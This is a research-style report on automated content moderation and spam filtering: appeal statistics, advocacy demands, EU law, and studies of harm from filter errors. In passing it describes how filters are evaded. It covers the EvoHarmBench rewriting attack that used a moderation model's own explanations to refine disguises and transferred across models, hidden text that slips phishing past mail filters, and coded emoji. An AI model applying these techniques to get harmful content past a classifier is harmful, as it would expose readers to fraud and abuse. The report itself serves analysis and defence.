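Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it examined over 2,100 decisions to leave content up and disagreed with 63% of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It also examined nearly 600 removals and disagreed with 52%. For posts that users had reported as hate speech, the share of leave-up decisions it disagreed with ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

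The cases are not a random sample, so these differences don't show that TikTok's filter is worse than YouTube's. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech and for better media submitted more than 1,000 of the leave-up cases that the centre examined, nearly half of the total. If they submitted mostly clear violations, the platforms would often lose even if they moderated well in general.

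One of the three organisations, digiQ, submitted mostly hate speech in Slovak that had either escaped automated filtering or never been assessed at all. The centre overturned 84% of the decisions in digiQ's cases.

Many of these posts seem to have needed no disguise. digiQ's cases included slurs and incitement to violence. Another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around a football match, many comparing Black players to monkeys. The centre has examined 20 of these disputes and disagreed with Meta every time. Defences against label flips would not solve a platform's failure to remove such comments.

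The centre made over 10,200 decisions, but in 72% of them the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. In the cases it could examine, the platforms were wrong 59% of the time. Counting the default rulings as mistakes would raise that figure to 88%.

The default decisions also weaken Meta's assurance to the Guardian that people can appeal. Of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. The centre's decisions are not binding. Of more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases, it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Disputes took 65 days on average, and by then most of a comment's readers have already seen it. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

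### What campaigners and the Oversight Board ask for

The digital-rights group EFF is mainly concerned with wrongful removals. In July 2026, it made eight recommendations to companies and lawmakers. It wants software to flag and prioritise posts for human moderators, who would interpret context and handle sensitive cases. It asks companies to disclose when they use automation and to audit it for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. It also wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly, and asks lawmakers not to pass laws that effectively force platforms to automate.

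To explain its distrust of automation, EFF cites documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee. According to these documents, the company's software for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That was older software for one kind of content, so the figure is weak evidence about today's language models. EFF also quotes a Human Rights Watch warning that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes disappears when platforms remove extremist content. EFF acknowledges that automation can spare moderators from disturbing material, and that better models might reduce both kinds of error.

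The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025) warns, in connection with posts about Palestine, that a bias in one language model spreads to every platform that uses it, unless each platform corrects it. By the same reasoning, a disguise that works on one site may work on every site that relies on the same model. *EvoHarmBench* found that about half of the benefit of rewriting carried over even to different models.

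CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, is more concerned about hateful posts that moderation misses. In October, CyberWell (2026) told the Oversight Board that people use coded language, mixtures of languages, humour and disclaimers to make hateful posts look harmless. In one example, an AI-generated video celebrating the Holocaust used a juice-box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell also wants platforms to enforce their rules consistently in comments, user names and audio, and against accounts with many followers.

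APC fears that cuts to Meta's integrity teams will leave hate speech and incitement unchecked in South Asia, where moderation failures have contributed to offline violence. The wrongful removals that employees describe have the same cause, since a team that loses the people who know a language can make both kinds of mistake.

The Oversight Board rules on individual moderation cases at Meta and makes recommendations to the company. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better detection. They also asked for regular audits based on actual performance, and urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The request for red-teaming results is the closest they came to asking for evidence on evasion,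 but their stated purpose was broader. They wanted to know how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the plan for its next study, invites advice on how to test and audit these systems and when to pass a case to a person. The board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. That should make its report better informed than outside criticism, but readers may be unable to check the parts that rely on confidential material. Meta must respond to the board's recommendations but need not adopt them. Meta says that by the end of 2025 it had committed to either implementing or "exploring the feasibility" of implementing 80% of 326 recommendations, though the second is a much weaker promise.

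### Where the demands conflict

A better model can reduce both wrongful removals and misses, but with a given model, a platform usually has to accept more of one to get fewer of the other. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts. A cautious setting removes 5,700 posts, of which 5,200 are hateful, so its precision is 91% and its recall 52%. A stricter setting removes 9,000, of which 7,500 are hateful. Recall rises to 75%, but wrongful removals triple from 500 to 1,500. CyberWell would have reason to welcome the stricter setting and EFF to oppose it. Meta presents its precision as a measure of how well it avoids mistakes, but it could raise that figure by removing only the most obvious violations.

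The juice-box emoji makes the choice harder, because most people who use it are writing about juice. A rule against the emoji would catch the coded posts but also parents' remarks about packed lunches. A model that considers the whole video can do better, but people who use the code can respond by making the rest of the post look more innocent.

Explaining moderation decisions to users can also help attackers. The Oversight Board regards better explanations as one of the main benefits of language models, and honest users need to know what was wrong with a post in order to appeal. But the attack in *EvoHarmBench* used the moderation model's reasons after each round to improve its disguises. A platform could name the rule a post broke without identifying the words that led to the decision. This would help attackers less, but it would also give innocent users less to argue against.

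Human reviewers must also divide their time between hearing appeals against removals and looking for misses. The staffing needed for human appeals is not obviously prohibitive. EU users appealed 165 million decisions in two years. Having a person review each of these once, for 30 seconds, would take about 690,000 hours a year, or about 430 full-time reviewers across all platforms. At a more careful five minutes each, it would take 4,300 reviewers. Audits of passed content would need additional people, and EFF's recommendation on appeals covers only users whose posts a platform has removed.

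### What the law requires on accuracy and evasion

The DSA sets no minimum accuracy, so a platform with a recall of 52% complies with the reporting rule by reporting that figure. On appeals, the Act partly meets EFF's position. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and platforms may not leave them to software alone, but a person need not decide each case. People whose reports a platform rejected can use the same complaint system, so the Act gives more weight to misses here than EFF does.

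At least once a year, the largest platforms must also assess the serious risks their services create, including how deliberate manipulation of the service affects those risks. They must then take reasonable measures to reduce them. The Act suggests testing and adapting algorithms as one such measure, and independent auditors check compliance each year. Under these provisions, a regulator could reasonably ask a platform how well its filter detects disguised text. But the Act doesn't define a test for this, set an acceptable failure rate or require platforms to publish how often altered posts get through.

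The EU's AI Act addresses evasion more explicitly, requiring high-risk AI systems to be protected, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. Its list of high-risk uses includes areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, but not online content moderation, so a comment filter doesn't have to meet this requirement.

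## Studies of the harm done by screening errors

A wrong label causes harm only through the events that follow it. When a mail filter passes a phishing email, the recipient still has to open it, believe it and type in a password, and a thief then has to use that password. When a newspaper's site publishes the hostel comment, someone has to read it and suffer from it or act on it. Researchers have measured many of these steps, but separately and mostly without disguised text. None of the following studies traced harm to a label flip.

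### How much money fraud takes

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. Most of those losses have little to do with mail filters. Investment fraud alone accounted for $8.6 billion, and according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), criminals who run cryptocurrency investment scams typically make contact through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps.

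Phishing and spoofing, including fraudulent texts and phone calls as well as email, drew the most complaints (191,561) but caused only $216 million in losses, about $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise drew 24,768 complaints and cost $3.05 billion, about $123,000 per complaint. Missing one fake supplier's invoice can therefore do as much damage as missing a hundred ordinary phishing emails that succeed.

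The FBI files each complaint under a single type of crime, so the phishing figure probably leaves out thefts that began with a phishing message but were filed under another type. An unknown number of victims never report the crime, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). The FBI's report also tags 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, as "AI related". The tag means only that the complaint mentioned AI, so it doesn't measure how often AI filters failed.

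British figures give a better idea of where fraud begins. Criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Of this, £576.4 million was authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into making the payment. Among the authorised push payment cases for which UK Finance has information on origins, email started 1% of cases and accounted for 7% of the money, while online sources such as social media and marketplaces started 66% of cases and accounted for 32% of the money. If these cases are typical, fraud that started by email took about £40 million.

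Email's share of the money appears to have fallen by almost half from 12% in 2022, but the share of unknown origin rose from 4% to 24% over the same period. Excluding money of unknown origin, email's share fell only from about 12.5% to 9%. The information comes from victims, who don't always know how the fraud began. UK Finance also has an interest in stressing online origins, because it wants technology companies to bear more of the cost of fraud.

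The £40 million excludes payments that thieves make themselves using phished passwords. UK Finance counts these as unauthorised fraud and doesn't report how many began with an email.

Scam victims in Britain often get their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that payment firms reimbursed 88% of the money lost in the scams its rules cover between October 2024 and March 2026. They repaid £316 million, which implies total losses of about £359 million. Much of the financial harm from a missed scam message therefore falls on payment firms, which had no control over the filter that missed it.

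### How many recipients act on a phishing email

Employers send their staff simulated phishing emails as training. They arrange for these emails to reach the inbox, so the exercises show what happens after a filter lets a message through.

The best recent evidence comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in which a Californian hospital system sent ten different phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months of 2023. A median of 10% of recipients clicked on the link, with rates ranging from 1–2% for the dullest emails to over 30% for the most tempting. More than half of the employees clicked at least once during the study. Training people who had clicked lowered the average failure rate by only 2%, so an employer can't count on training to make up for a weak filter.

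In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 192,840 simulated emails that an American university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of them, but a click does not necessarily cause a loss. In the campaigns that asked for a password, about 3% of recipients supplied one. Recipients reported only 5.6% of the emails, which suggests that they would tell a mail provider about few of the harmful emails its filter misses.

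The risk also varies between employees. Those who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. The harm done by a missed email can therefore depend on who receives it.

Few researchers have been able to follow real victims. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did so on a large scale in *Sunrise to Sunset* and found that a small number of very successful campaigns accounted for 89% of victims. According to a summary by the training company PhishingBox, *New research finds that 7.42 percent of victims who visit phishing sites*, 7.42% of known visitors to the phishing sites suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after entering their details. PhishingBox adds that the true share is probably higher, because much of the traffic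 could have come from visitors the researchers couldn't identify.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a label flip might cost. In the invented company from the discussion of working email filters, hidden text let through 7,200 extra phishing emails:

clicks = 7,200 × 10% = 720

fraudulent transactions = 720 × 7.42% ≈ 53

The result would be about 5 if 1% of recipients clicked, as with the hospital's least tempting emails, and about 160 if 30% did, as with the most tempting. The estimate combines an invented flip rate with the behaviour of hospital staff in 2023 and of phishing victims several years earlier, so it can give only an order of magnitude. It also assumes that the disguise doesn't change how people react. That is reasonable for text the recipient can't see, but a reworded email may be more or less convincing than the original.

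Testing that directly is difficult. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares emails written by language models with real phishing emails, but it measures how suspicious the emails look to people, because sending personalised attacks to their targets would raise serious ethical concerns. If a few campaigns cause most of the harm, as they did in 2020, an average over all missed emails is also a poor guide to that harm. A filter's miss rate could fall while losses from missed emails rose, if the one campaign it missed was effective.

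### What happens when people see fewer toxic comments

Researchers can't ethically publish more abuse to study its effects, but they can hide some of what is already there. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), 742 people installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group without telling them. It hid the 7% of posts, comments and replies that a classifier predicted at least 30% of people would call toxic. The average toxicity of what this group saw fell by 73%.

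Over the next six weeks, the average toxicity of these users' own posts and comments was 30% lower on Facebook and 25% lower on Twitter. This is good evidence that toxicity spreads from one user to another, so a disguised comment could do harm beyond its first readers. If they understand the insult and reply with insults of their own, their replies add to the abuse on the site, though the filter may catch undisguised replies.

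The users also spent about 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. A platform may therefore lose money by removing toxic comments, at least in the short run. In a separate survey experiment, people who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, though there was some evidence that they would want more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones. Engagement is therefore a bad measure of whether a missed comment did harm, because people click on things they would rather not have seen.

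A later experiment by an overlapping team, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit. Unexpectedly, after six weeks without most toxic posts, participants reported symptoms of anxiety and depression that were 0.15 standard deviations worse than the control group's. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. The effect was still visible at twelve weeks, though measured less precisely.

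The researchers think that users learn from toxic posts what people around them care about. Participants who saw fewer of these posts reported more loneliness, and the effect on symptoms was larger among people whose feeds came mostly from peers. That effect was close to zero on Reddit, where people gather around topics rather than friends.

This result deserves to be taken seriously because it came from a randomised, preregistered design and was similar in two separate waves, but it is a weak argument for letting abuse through. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the main analysis, although dropout was unrelated to treatment. All the participants used social media mainly on a desktop computer. The threshold was also low enough to hide much ordinary rudeness, so the effect of hiding only threats or severe hate could be quite different.

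Participants also lost sight of posts that their friends could still see, whereas a site's filter hides a comment from everyone. People may feel lonelier when they miss an argument that everybody else is following than when nobody can see it. The average also combines onlookers with the people the comments target. A refugee who lives in the hostel presumably won't read the comment as a sign of what her friends care about. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues write that their findings don't imply that moderation is futile or harmful, and suggest labelling toxic posts so that users can decide whether to look.

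A more basic limitation is that neither experiment measured how comments disguised well enough to flip a classifier's label affect people. The extensions could hide only what their classifiers recognised, so these comments stayed on the screen in every group.

### Online hate and violence offline

The most serious harm the hostel comment might lead to is an attack on the hostel. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which fines large platforms for failing to remove hateful posts, provided a test of the link between such posts and attacks. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes more in places with greater exposure to far-right social media, by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure.

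The change online was also modest, with an earlier version of the paper by Jiménez Durán and colleagues associating the law with a 4% reduction in the toxicity of refugee-related tweets by far-right users. It is more believable that posts lead to crime when a small change in crime follows a small change in what people wrote. But the estimated effect of the law would also include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time and affected far-right areas more than others. The law may have worked by frightening users as well as by removing their posts. If deterrence was what mattered, a filter that fails unnoticed wouldn't have the opposite effect.

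The study also can't show whether platforms removed the right posts. The German government reviewed the law in 2020 and said it lacked the data to judge the quality of the platforms' decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*. Some of the fall in hate crime could in principle have come from moderation that also wrongly removed many posts.

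In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, an article on the same law, Müller and Schwarz (2025) accept that removing posts may distort online speech. They propose having language models soften hateful posts instead, which is much the same thing attackers did in the rewording experiments to get past GPT-4o.

### Who loses from fake reviews

Fake reviews are easier to study than abuse because researchers can show them to shoppers with little harm. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, asked 10,000 people in Britain to choose one of five equally priced products on a site that resembled Amazon. More people chose the worst product when it had fake positive reviews, and the researchers estimated the loss to shoppers at about 12 cents for each dollar spent.

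Teaching participants about fake reviews reduced this loss by 44%. That is surprising, because people in "Hidden Persuaders" were bad at recognising individual fakes. Perhaps the lesson made people trust reviews less in general. If so, it would also harm honest sellers with good reviews.

The experiment shows how a fake review affects a shopper who sees it. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) provides evidence from a real market by tracking Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Ratings rose briefly, and a temporary change in Amazon's policy made it possible to show that the manipulation had a large effect on sales. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. Buyers had apparently been getting goods that were worse than their ratings suggested,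 while better products lost sales to them.

Fake complaints directly harm the businesses they target. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (Luca, 2016) compared restaurants just above and just below the points at which Yelp rounds its ratings, and found that an extra star raised revenue by 5–9%. The study covered ratings in general, not fakes, but it suggests that businesses with few reviews are most at risk. A single one-star review lowers a restaurant's average from 4.0 to 3.94 if it has 50 reviews, but from 4.0 to 3.4 if it has only four.

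Official fraud figures reveal little about the harm done by fake reviews. British victims lost £118.1 million in 2025 to purchase scams, in which they pay for goods that never arrive, but UK Finance doesn't record whether a fake review persuaded them. Fraud statistics also leave out the cost of mediocre products bought because of fake reviews, since most buyers never learn they were deceived.

None of this depends on whether a filter was fooled or simply had nothing to go on.

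### When a filter blocks the wrong thing

Legitimate emails lost to spam filters are even harder to count than successful phishing emails. A fraud victim eventually notices that the money is gone, but someone whose job offer went to the spam folder may never learn of it. There is also no equivalent of the FBI's complaint centre for reporting lost emails.

For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020*, Iqbal and colleagues (2022) signed up new email accounts for American candidates' mailing lists and measured how much of the mail went to spam. Gmail sent a much larger share of right-wing candidates' emails to spam than left-wing candidates', while Outlook and Yahoo did the reverse. The study doesn't show that anybody intended this or that it lost any candidate votes. It is also unclear how many of these emails were filtered by mistake, since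 many people would consider frequent fundraising emails spam.

Toxicity filters' mistakes affect some speakers more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on common research collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The models had learned this from human annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told about the author's dialect. Those models were small, older classifiers. Newer ones may do better on dialect, but learned shortcuts haven't disappeared. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, tends to flag harmless comments that contain "you".

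Words for identities cause similar problems. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, which audited Twitch's AutoMod, also tested harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage. AutoMod blocked up to 89.5% of them. Because it relied on slurs to detect hate, AutoMod let hateful posts through and also silenced some of the people those posts attacked.

Error rates like these show who is blocked, but not how it harms them. The mental-health experiment provides a little evidence about harm to readers. For some participants, it hid randomly chosen posts instead of toxic ones, much as a very careless filter might. Their symptoms didn't get worse. The estimate was an improvement of 0.08 standard deviations, with a standard error of the same size, which is compatible with no effect.

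Wrongful blocks may be harder on the people who write comments than on those who read them. The extension never hid what participants wrote themselves, so the experiment couldn't measure how people feel when no one sees their comments, or how many blocked users stop posting, lose customers or move to another site. The harm may also build up, because someone whose dialect doubles the chance of a wrongful block faces that higher risk with every comment. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of one group's harmless comments and 2% of another's, the chance of at least one block in 50 comments is 39% for the first group and 64% for the second, assuming the errors are independent.

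### The people who read the queue

Every remedy that sends more items to human review moves some of the burden to moderators. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, surveyed moderators and found more psychological distress among those who saw disturbing material more often. A survey like this can't rule out other explanations. Moderators who see the most disturbing material may also have the worst managers, and those who suffered most may have left the job before the survey.

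Even if exposure to distressing material is the cause, handling more cases doesn't always add much exposure. In the worked model of a moderation queue, the confidence gate sent reviewers more than a hundred harmless comments for every harmful one, so they would mostly suffer from monotony. A moderator who handles only reports of abuse may see far more distressing material in an hour without reading any more comments.

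A filter that automatically removes obvious abuse spares moderators from seeing it. When a label flip makes the filter accept an abusive comment, the comment can reach readers without a moderator seeing it.

### How the evidence compares

The table sets out the strongest evidence for each harm and the step that nobody has measured well.

| Harm | Strongest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing losses | Randomised trial of clicks; reported losses | How many of the emails had fooled a filter |
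| Toxic comments | Randomised hiding of recognised toxicity | Effects of disguised comments, and effects on targets |
| Offline violence | Comparison of places before and after a law | Which posts mattered, and whether removals were correct |
| Fake reviews | Randomised shopping experiment; Amazon sales | How many fakes a better filter would have stopped |
| Wrongful blocking | Error rates for dialects and sensitive words | What blocked people lose |
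| Harm to moderators | Survey of exposure and distress | Effect of sending moderators more cases |

The evidence is strongest for fake reviews and phishing, where researchers can observe both the behaviour and the money involved. The experiments on toxic comments are just as rigorous, but their results conflict on whether moderation benefits the average reader, and the study of violence measured a small effect of a whole law. The evidence on consequences is weakest for wrongful blocking, even though its error rates are among the easiest to measure. An operator who weighs only documented losses will therefore tend to make the filter too strict, because the loss from a missed scam is usually easier to document than the harm to a person whose comment was wrongly blocked.
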